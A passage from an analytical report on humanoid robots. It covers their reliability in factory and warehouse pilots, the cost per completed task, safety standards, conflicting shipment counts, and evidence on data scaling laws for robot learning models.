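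Xiaomi's failure rate fell from about one task in ten to one in 50 within four months. Nexithon Technologies also describes a factory trial in which PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. This supports a reliability of at least 99.87%, by the method used earlier for unbroken runs of success, but only for the conditions of that single shift.

BMW's numbers work out to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The company had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage for the pilot. Figure has since put 40 of its newer robots into the same plant, according to Sacra.

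GXO, a logistics company, has the longest record with a humanoid. At its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, estimates that the whole site averaged 196 totes a day, since Digit took about 510 days to reach 100,000. The article compares that pace to a single worker's shift. Agility lists three robots there. An average over calendar days doesn't show whether the robots were slow or idle, and no company has published how many totes a Digit moves in an hour. The 98% accuracy figure is measured "while on-task", so it excludes any time when the robot was not working.

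GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects that to take a couple more years. GXO is still taking Digit to two more sites in early 2027. It has also agreed on a plan with another maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 robots over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). 钛媒体 suggests that GXO is paying for early experience in the hope that the robots will improve. New orders from GXO are therefore weak evidence that the current robots pay for themselves.

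There is less evidence from homes. The company 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. Salvador notes that NEO arrives with only basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores. Loki Robotics says its wheeled cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months but needed teleoperation in many unusual situations. In both cases, a finished chore may involve a good deal of human work.

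### What a completed task costs

The intervention rate is how often a person must help a working robot, per task or per hour. A robot that needs help with only a small share of its tasks can still need it often if it works quickly. At 45 tasks an hour, a robot that needs help with 5% of its tasks needs it about every 27 minutes. At 1%, it needs help about every two and a quarter hours.

A buyer can combine this rate with price, hours and speed to get the cost of each completed task:

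cost per task = C / (H × N × s) + f × (m / 60) × w

Here C is the robot's yearly cost, H is the hours it works in a year, N is the number of tasks a person completes in an hour, and s is the robot's speed as a fraction of the person's. The second part is the cost of help, where f is the share of tasks that need it, m is the minutes of a worker's time each of those tasks takes, and w is the worker's hourly cost.

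A Digit costs about $102,000 a year to lease, plus $5,000 a year if the buyer spreads the set-up fee over five years, according to Agility's stock-market filing (reported in Rojas, 2026, *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*). Agility compares the robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. Agility has not published Digit's speed or intervention rate, so the example below assumes that a person moves 60 totes an hour, that the robot works at 75% of that speed, and that each failure takes five minutes of a worker's time.

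1. On two ten-hour shifts, six days a week, the robot works 6,240 hours a year. Dividing $107,000 by 6,240 gives $17.15 an hour.
2. The robot moves 45 totes an hour, so each one costs 38.1 cents before any help.
3. At 99% reliability, help adds 0.01 × (5/60) × $30.50, or 2.5 cents. The total is 40.6 cents.
4. A person costs $30.50 / 60, or 50.8 cents a tote. The robot saves about 10 cents a tote, or $28,600 a year.
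5. At 95% reliability, help adds 12.7 cents and the total rises to 50.8 cents. The saving has gone.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Cost per tote at 99% | Cost per tote at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.6 cents | 50.8 cents |
| Each failure takes one minute to fix | 38.6 cents | 40.6 cents |
| The robot stands idle during each fix | 42.1 cents | 58.0 cents |
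| The robot works at half a person's speed | 59.7 cents | 69.9 cents |
| The robot works one 40-hour week | 116.9 cents | 127.0 cents |
| A person does the job | 50.8 cents | 50.8 cents |

The number of hours the robot works each week matters most. On a single 40-hour shift, the lease alone comes to about $51 an hour, and Rojas puts the break-even point at about 68 hours a week, even for a robot as fast as a person. The half-speed row may be the most realistic for now, since Rojas reports that it takes roughly two humanoids to match one worker's output. At that speed, the robot costs more than the person at either level of reliability.

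The second row shows why developers work on quick recovery as well as on fewer failures. In the original example, the robot breaks even if a worker spends an average of no more than 15 seconds per tote helping it. That allows 25 minutes of help per failure at 99% reliability but only five minutes at 95%.

These sums hold only if the worker has other useful work between calls. At 95% reliability each robot needs about 11 minutes of help an hour, so one person could look after five robots at most, and fewer in practice because some would fail at the same time. A site with a single robot may have to pay someone to stand by. The sums also leave out damage. If one tote in 1,000 ended in $100 of broken goods, that would add 10 cents to the cost of each tote and cancel nearly all of the saving at 99% reliability. People break things too, so a fair comparison would include the damage they cause.

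Other estimates are much lower. The consultancy Roland Berger projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $2 an hour to run, but Rojas points out that this excludes the cost of buying or leasing the machine. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12 an hour.

Lease prices could fall. Agility's finance chief expects the materials for a Digit 5, the next model, to cost about $150,000 at launch and about $30,000 if the company builds 10,000 a year, according to 钛媒体. But 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) reports that Agility's cost of sales in 2025 was about two and a half times its revenue, so a buyer can't assume that today's price covers the cost of the service.

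### Batteries and repairs

The current Digit can't work the 20-hour day assumed in the example. Digit 4 runs for about four hours on a charge and takes about two hours to recharge, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. Over a six-day week, that raises the lease to about $21 an hour and the cost per tote at 99% reliability from 40.6 to 50.2 cents, almost the same as the person's.

Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes at a time and recharges in about nine minutes, so it could in principle work nearly 22 hours a day, though some reports took the short running time for a step backwards. Agility plans to supply early customers in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally from the end of that year or early 2028.

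Actual working hours appear to be far below either limit. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours in total across its customers' sites. 钛媒体 estimates that each robot works 720 to 2,400 hours a year, assuming three to five robots per site and one to two years of operation. The fleet size is a rough guess, but even 2,400 hours a year would put the lease at about $45 an hour. If the estimate is close, better batteries will not help much until customers have more work that the robot can do.

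Repairs further reduce a robot's working hours. Sacra reports that the BMW pilot exposed reliability problems in Figure 02's forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next robot. Digit's lease includes maintenance, but the customer still loses the robot's work while it is out of service. A buyer should ask for uptime, the share of planned hours when the robot was able to work. Nexithon Technologies found no published uptime figure for Digit.

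### Safety standards for robots that can fall

Stopping an ordinary robot arm in an emergency is fairly simple, because it stands on a fixed base. Cutting the power to a legged humanoid could make it fall on someone, so the usual safety rules are hard to apply.

Existing international standards do not fully cover robots that balance actively while moving around industrial sites. According to a proposal to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) does not deal with the risks of moving about, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes machines that balance actively. A third standard, ISO 13482, covers robots outside industrial settings.

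A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early version that national experts comment on. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the final text should arrive around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version, begun in January 2026. Buyers in late 2026 therefore have to assess the risk of a fall without a finished standard for that risk.

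The final text will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It will also exclude robots whose travel a person controls entirely. A separate second part will cover how a company fits a robot into a particular site.

Until then, the simplest protection is to keep people and robots apart, as BMW did with its barriers. But a barrier takes up floor space, and workers take longer to fix each failure because they have to stop the robot and go inside. In the example above, increasing the time per fix from one minute to five removed the whole saving at 95% reliability.

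Agility intends Digit 5 to work without that separation. O'Brien's *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hurst, the company's chief robot officer, told investors that coming versions would be able to work alongside people. Agility's announcement, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), calls the robot "cooperatively safe". The extra sensors and safety computers are one reason its materials cost about $25,000 more than Digit 4's. Agility had built only about ten of the new robots by November, so there is very little experience yet of how they behave around people.

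## Counting the robots that have been shipped and put to work

Agility has built about ten Digit 5 robots, but that figure doesn't show how many are at work. Neither do the figures announced for other humanoids, which run into the thousands but can refer to orders, factory capacity, robots built or robots shipped.

### From an order to a working robot

| Stage | What it counts | Who usually reports it |
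|---|---|---|
| Orders | Robots a buyer has agreed to take, sometimes only if trials succeed | Makers, sometimes buyers |
| Production capacity | Robots a factory could build in a year at full output | Makers |
| Units built | Finished robots, including prototypes and unsold stock | Makers |
| Units shipped | Robots delivered to a buyer, whatever the buyer does with them | Makers and market-research firms |
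| Units in use | Robots working regularly for a user | Makers and users, one site at a time |
| Units working without teleoperation | Robots in use that nobody steers from a distance | Hardly anyone |

Orders and capacity relate to future shipments, which may not happen. Apptronik's plan with GXO for up to 1,000 robots, for example, depends on trials that may fail. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes aggressive plans at Tesla and Figure for new production lines, but each company shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026).

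AgiBot, a Shanghai company that ships more humanoids than any other, had built 20,000 robots in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped about 5,200 in 2025, by the research firm IDC's count in CGTN's *IDC report* (2026), and Counterpoint's figures imply about 14,300 more in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 19,500. This suggests that AgiBot ships nearly every robot it builds, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different firms and leave out shipments before 2025.

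There is much less public evidence of what happens to robots after delivery. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) lists more than 300 AgiBot robots performing and guiding tours at a theme park in Hengqin, 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores, and an unstated number inspecting tablet computers at a Longcheer factory. The theme park and store robots make up about 2% of the robots AgiBot has built. AgiBot surely has other robots in use, but these are the ones an outsider could go and look for. The article describes only the factory robots as working independently.

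### Why the counts for early 2026 differ so much

The lowest estimate for the first half of 2026 is about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide, which TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) attributes to Smart Analytics Global. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the figures by maker. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Ten days later, Yu (2026) published the same figure in the trade paper DIGITIMES, in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, so it is probably Counterpoint's estimate.

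IDC's total is nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the two largest makers. Two Chinese industry bodies report much higher numbers. An application alliance puts shipments by Chinese makers alone above 30,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The Committee of 100 puts China's shipments above 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

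| Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | TechNode |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,300 | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,400 | Koetsier |
| Application alliance | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – | – | ChinaTechNews |
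| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000, China only | – | – | – | Tao and Zhang |

IDC's total is higher than Counterpoint's even though IDC counts fewer robots from both AgiBot and Unitree. The fifth column, calculated by subtraction, shows that the whole difference comes from smaller makers, for which IDC counts roughly twice as many robots. One possible reason is that IDC includes more of the small, cheap humanoids that makers have begun to sell online to families. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) mentions these in its account of IDC's figures. Counterpoint also counts small humanoids, so the two firms may use different lower limits or follow different makers.

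The committee's figure is hard to reconcile with any of the others. Even with the highest estimates for AgiBot and Unitree, more than 23,000 robots would have to come from other Chinese makers, about four times what Counterpoint found for all other makers worldwide. Tao and Zhang do not define "humanoid" or "shipment". The committee may have included educational robots that other counters leave out, or robots built but not yet sold. Until the committee publishes its counting rules, forecasters should not use the number as a starting point.

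The term "humanoid" can cover robots with wheels instead of legs and robots smaller than a person. Counterpoint's total includes Galbot, whose models include a pair of arms on a wheeled base, and Counterpoint also discusses AgiBot's wheeled G series along with the company's legged robots. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credits to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size.

The meaning of "shipped" varies too. Morgan Stanley's forecasts count only external sales and leave out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for internal use, according to an article from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). That rule would exclude the humanoids Xiaomi built for its own car factory. Deliveries to affiliated firms are less clear. AgiBot promotes a rental service called SHAREBOT, and a robot that goes from a maker to a linked rental business could be a sale in one count and an internal transfer in another.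 Counterpoint's release gives no rule for such deliveries.

AgiBot's shipment count can be partly checked against its revenue. The company reported 1.05 billion yuan for all of 2025 and nearly 2 billion for the first half of 2026, about 1.9 times as much. Shipments grew by the same factor if Counterpoint's count of 9,700 is compared with Omdia's 5,168 for 2025, as reported by TechNode (2026). AgiBot is therefore unlikely to have inflated its total with thousands of very cheap machines, although both the revenue and shipment figures could include sales to affiliates.

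### Growth since 2025

Estimates for 2025 also vary, from about 13,000 humanoids (Omdia) to 16,000 (Counterpoint) and 18,000 (IDC). Counterpoint called its figure "installations", but the growth rate in its later report on shipments implies almost the same number for 2025, so the term isn't evidence that anyone checked whether the robots were running.

IDC's headline growth rate of 432% compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when makers shipped only about 4,700 robots. If IDC has not revised its total for 2025, makers shipped about 13,300 more in the second half of that year, and shipments grew 88% from then to the first half of 2026. Both rates are correct, but extrapolating the 432% rate soon produces absurdly high numbers.

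IDC's revenue and shipment figures give an average price of about $37,000 per robot in the first half of 2025, about $24,000 for 2025 as a whole, and just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. The average depends on the mix of small and full-size robots, so it is a poor guide to whether any particular model has become cheaper.

Counterpoint published its third-quarter count on 4 December. ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 humanoids were shipped in the quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The table converts Counterpoint's shares into approximate numbers of robots.

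| Maker | Share, first half | Average per quarter | Share, third quarter | Robots in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 4,850 | 28.8% | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 31% | 3,500 | 26.1% | 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 4.4% | 500 | 19.8% | 3,200 |
| Galbot | 5% | 550 | 5.0% | 800 |
| All others | 17% | 1,800 | 20.3% | 3,200 |

AgiBot kept first place but shipped slightly fewer robots than in an average quarter of the first half. More than half of the overall increase came from UBTECH, a listed Chinese company that sells mainly to car and electronics factories. However, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), Counterpoint attributes most of the market's growth to robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Either UBTECH has found many customers outside factories, or Counterpoint is measuring growth from a year earlier.

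### Who makes them, who buys them and what for

Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count for the first half of 2026, and customers in China bought 77.9%. News reports sometimes confuse the two shares. For instance, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that China shipped 19,000 robots, but that is the number customers in China bought. The difference between the shares suggests that Chinese companies sold about 4,000 abroad.

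Selling robots to the United States may become harder. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots, though models it had already approved can still be sold (IDC, *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?*, 2026).

Counterpoint's breakdown by use shows how few humanoids go to the kind of job that Digit does at GXO.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
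|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data production | 63% | 13,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

IDC uses slightly different categories but reaches a similar result. Research and education, performance, and government data-collection centres accounted for 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. At data-collection centres, people typically steer the robots to record demonstrations, so a robot may run all day without doing anything autonomously.

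The fall from 83.8% to 69% is a real change. By IDC's figures, about 7,700 humanoids went to other uses in six months, compared with about 2,900 in all of 2025. These uses include shops, tourism and private homes as well as factories.

Smart Analytics Global appears to contradict both firms, since it reports that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments. This is probably because "commercial" includes robots rented out for performances, and AgiBot's small X series is popular with Chinese companies that offer such rentals. The 70% could easily be mistaken for the share of robots doing factory work. Counterpoint puts factory and warehouse work together at 18%.

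Company accounts would be better evidence than outside estimates if they showed who used the robots. Global Times reports that Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but it doesn't break these figures down by how the robots were used. Counterpoint says Unitree's main humanoid, the G1, is strongest in the research and education market.

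### An estimate of robots doing physical work by themselves

The number of humanoids from one period's shipments that now work in factories and warehouses without teleoperation is

N = S × w × r × a

where S is the number shipped, w the share that went to factories and warehouses, r the share of those in regular use, and a the share of robots in regular use that nobody steers. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 give S = 22,000 and w = 0.18, or about 4,000 robots. There are no published figures for r and a, so these have to be assumptions.

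1. If half of the robots are in regular use and half of those work without teleoperation, N is about 1,000.
2. If the shares are 80% and 90%, N is about 2,900.

So when 22,000 robots are announced, between 1,000 and 2,900 may be doing this kind of work, or fewer if many are still in trials. Including service and guidance robots would roughly double that range. Those robots do regular paid work, but greeting visitors requires little handling of objects, so anyone forecasting "deployed humanoids" has to specify in advance whether they count.

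### Compared with ordinary robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation. Makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. They shipped 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids that year, equal to 2% to 3% of industrial installations.

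Even that comparison overstates the use of humanoids, because a factory normally installs an industrial robot for a specific job, while most humanoids go to laboratories and stages. About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, just over 1% of the number of industrial robots installed in an average six months of 2025. The federation also estimates how many industrial robots are still in operation. Humanoid shipment totals include no such estimate, and adding up several years of shipments would count machines that have broken or gone into storage.

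Humanoid shipment counts also leave out much of the progress in learned control, such as when a factory puts a learned policy on an arm it already owns. IDC valued China's 2025 market for industrial robots that can sense, learn and adapt at 5.74 billion yuan, of which 3.62 billion (63%) was for systems built on ordinary industrial robots.

### What growing shipments say about ability

Rising shipments are good evidence that makers can build humanoids in volume and that buyers will pay for them, but weak evidence that the robots have become more capable. Shipments could triple with no change in the success rate on any handling task. For example, a university may buy a humanoid because the robot can't yet do useful work and needs research. A theme park needs a robot that can keep its balance and entertain people, even if it can't plug in a charger.

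Sales to factories are more informative, but a first order may be only a trial. UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for Walker S robots to 5,000, from an earlier range of 2,000 to 3,000. A second order from a factory that had measured the robots' output for a year would be much stronger evidence that they can do the work, unless the factory was mainly paying to gain early experience with them, as GXO may be.

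## Testing whether robot models improve predictably with more data

Since shipments are weak evidence of what robots can do, a forecaster needs another way to judge how quickly they are improving. Researchers found that language models' error falls along a smooth curve as training data grows, so a developer can estimate how good a larger model will be before training it. Several groups have looked for a similar curve in robot models.

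### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. The robotics company Generalist reports one for its GEN-0 model in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025):

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error, or how far the model's predicted movements are from the ones a person made in recordings kept out of training. D is the amount of pretraining data, and Dc and α are constants chosen to fit the results. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−α), whatever the value of Dc, so halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

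| α | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 79% |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 63% |
| 0.3 | About 10 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |

These values of α are illustrative, because Generalist's text gives the formula without the fitted constants. A small difference in α can determine whether a plan is feasible, because a company could perhaps collect ten times as much data in a few years but is unlikely to collect a thousand times as much.

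The formula also implies that error falls towards zero if the data keeps growing. Many researchers add a constant E for the error that more data cannot remove, for instance because two people fold the same shirt differently. A curve that levels off at E can look the same as one that keeps falling towards zero until the data grows far beyond the measured range.

### Generalist's GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

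Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces when it announced GEN-0 in November 2025. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned each model on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and measured its prediction error. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16 sets.

Model size mattered too. A model with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. If this holds generally, a laboratory that tests only small models could wrongly conclude that more data doesn't help.

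Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rates rose with the amount of pretraining data. In one comparison, the models had only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks being tested. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, a model pretrained on about 500,000 hours of recordings from cheap devices worn by people. Pretraining used no robot data, and the model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. The company's headline averages match the results on the three tasks for which it published full comparisons.

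| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. It gives no trial counts for these rates, but it reports long runs without a failure: more than 1,800 blocks packed, 200 boxes folded, 100 phones packed and 86 T-shirts folded. The method used earlier for such runs gives a lower bound on reliability of 99.8% for the blocks, but only 98.5% for the boxes, 97% for the phones and 96.6% for the T-shirts. These figures assume that Generalist did not pick its best run out of several.

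More data probably explains only part of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The data grew by a factor of 1.9, which at α = 0.3 would lower prediction error by about 17%. The average failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36% to 1%. Generalist also changed the training method, used more computing power and let the robots learn from their own attempts.

GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a test in which the model attempted each task immediately after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration went into the model's 30-second memory and did not change its parameters. Average success over ten tasks was 59%. It rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations.

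The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar, so these rates don't apply to clearing a kitchen. The rates are still striking because Generalist had not trained the model to learn from single examples. The company also reports that prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining. But it changed the model's design and training method during those months, so the fall can't be attributed to data alone.

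Generalist ran all of these tests itself. Other groups, using their own models and much smaller datasets, have also found that more data lowers error. Their studies do not confirm the 99% and 59% success rates, or the point at which small models stop improving.

### More places or more demonstrations

Data can be measured by the number of places, objects and demonstrations it includes, as well as by hours. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied these three numbers separately. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, always in places or with objects that were not in the training data.

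For pouring water and for putting a computer mouse on its mat, performance was scored with partial credit, and the shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of training places and objects grew. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 places and a different object in each, about 50 demonstrations per place were enough. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting data this way for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places, respectively.

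The team's formula predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, about 37 times as many as the team used. Nobody had tested that prediction when the paper came out, and each curve was fitted to only six points. Each policy also learned only one task, so the study can't show how much data a robot needs to learn many tasks.

The same study partly supports Generalist's finding on model size. Enlarging the part of the network that processes images raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the part that generates movements did not help.

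### What a survey of 327 papers found

In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment, using the failure rate on tasks as the error. The right-hand column below shows 2^(1/α), calculated from their exponents for data.

| Experiments | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures |
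|---|---|---|
| All, median | 0.217 | 24 times |
| All, mean | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Familiar tasks, mean | 0.389 | 6 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks, mean | 0.155 | About 90 times |

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks matters most for general-purpose robots. A company can expect more data to bring a fairly large improvement on a job the robot already knows, but the same amount of data helps much less with jobs it has never seen.

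At the median exponent, cutting failures from 10% to 1% would take about 40,000 times the data. GEN-1's results suggest that other methods, such as letting a well-pretrained robot practise one task, can achieve high reliability with less data.

The exponents are rough estimates. Many experiments had only two or three data points, and Sartor and Thompson required just three for a fit. Their formula has three adjustable constants, so it can usually pass through three points almost exactly, even if the pattern isn't real. In a typical experiment the largest dataset was only ten times the smallest, so "24 times" is an extrapolation. The averages also exclude the 13% of fits with exponents outside the range from 0 to 1, including cases where more data did not help.

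### Learning from video of human hands

Robot demonstrations are slow to collect, so NVIDIA tested whether recordings of people could replace most of them. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated wrist and finger positions in each frame and converted them into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints. The team then fine-tuned each model on robot demonstrations of tasks such as sorting cards and drawing liquid into a syringe.

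The average partial-credit score on the real robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. Prediction error on human recordings followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D).

The paper defines D as hours, but the formula gives a negative error at 20,000 hours unless D is in thousands of hours. With D in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the measured range. The law is log-linear, so each doubling of the data removes the same amount of error, rather than the same percentage as under a power law.

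The log-linear law can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts zero error at about three million hours. A power law with α = 0.16 through the same endpoints stays within 3% of the log-linear law across the measured range. But at one million hours, the collection size *HumanNet* (2026) aims for, the power law predicts an error about 2.5 times as high as the log-linear law does. An excellent fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence of what fifty times as much data would achieve.

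Results from two other groups support the main finding. *Motus2* (2026) reports that error fell log-linearly as the amount of human recordings made with paired cameras increased from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) isolates the effect of human video by changing only its amount and keeping the robot data and number of training steps the same. Success on real robots rose at each of four steps from zero to 7,831 hours. With 80 trials per model, any one of those rises could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all four were.

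Zheng and colleagues also report 88% success at folding shirts after "a single robot demonstration", but the model had also seen 100 human demonstrations of the task, filmed from the robot's viewpoint. It had also gone through an intermediate training stage, using about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data from similar table-top tasks. Models trained without one or the other of this stage and the large-scale pretraining failed. Human video seems to greatly reduce the need for robot data without removing it.

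### Why lower prediction error may not bring more success

Prediction error is easy to measure because a computer can calculate it from recordings without moving a robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared it with the results of 930 real trials in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The trials used four types of policy trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations.

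The policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials on this task, the arm never left its starting position. Testing on the recordings could not detect this fault because the person in them always moved eventually. The recordings also began with a short pause, and a policy that stays still matches those frames perfectly. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, the success rate rose from 5% (2 of 40 trials) to 49% (34 of 70), even though prediction error on the shortened recordings was slightly higher.

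The policies' prediction errors are hard to compare because some were measured over longer stretches of movement than others, but those of SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only trials in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Prediction error was therefore a fair guide to skill once the robot had started moving, but it did not reflect the most common failure, which was not moving at all.

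Within each type of policy, those with lower error had higher success rates. But the link was no stronger than differences in the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and it disappeared among policies trained on the same demonstrations. In the NVIDIA study, Zheng and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, so two measures that both improve with data were bound to improve together. Their curve can help a company decide how much data to buy, but it doesn't show that the model with the lower error will work better when two models are trained on equal amounts of data.

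*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a harder task, plugging in a network cable with a five-fingered hand. The team trained 281 policies, ran about 1,700 real trials and checked 67 measures that a computer can calculate from recordings. Only five measures reliably tracked success at inserting the plug, and only within one type of policy. All five related to how short and smooth the predicted path was. Design choices had much larger effects. Cropping the camera's view to the area around the connector raised one policy's success rate at picking it up from 0% to 100%.

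The mismatch has several causes. A small error can carry the robot into a position that no recording contains, where its next error is likely to be larger. Average error also gives every moment equal weight, although an error of a few millimetres at the socket may make the task fail. And when a task can be done in two good ways, a policy that uses one gets a bad score if the demonstrator used the other.

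Long tasks make the relationship even more uneven, so a smooth fall in error can produce a sudden jump in useful ability or almost none. In the earlier example of a 20-step task without retries, halving a 10% failure rate per step triples the success rate on the whole task, but halving a 1% failure rate raises it only slightly.

It also matters which error a developer has plotted. Many policies learn by removing random noise that the training program has added to demonstrations, and their "validation loss" measures their error in doing this on new recordings. In Cowling's experiments, this loss rose two- to five-fold during training, while the movements the policies produced stayed as accurate or improved. A developer who relied on the loss alone would have stopped training at the first saved version.

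### The 100,000-year data gap

Even if robot scaling laws hold, there may not be enough data to follow them very far. The roboticist Ken Goldberg argues this in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year. Goldberg and Euchner discuss the same shortage in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview published in January 2026.

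The estimate depends on how one converts data into time. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, a short blog post, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or 23,400 tokens an hour. At those rates,

years = tokens / (23,400 × hours of reading per year).

| Amount of text | Reading round the clock | Reading 2,000 hours a year |
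|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens | 9,800 years | 43,000 years |
| 20 trillion tokens | 98,000 years | 430,000 years |

So different reasonable assumptions can change the answer by a factor of more than 40. Sawtell-Rickson's own result is 20,000 years. Round-the-clock years are the fairest unit for comparison with robot data, because a year of recordings normally means 8,760 hours.

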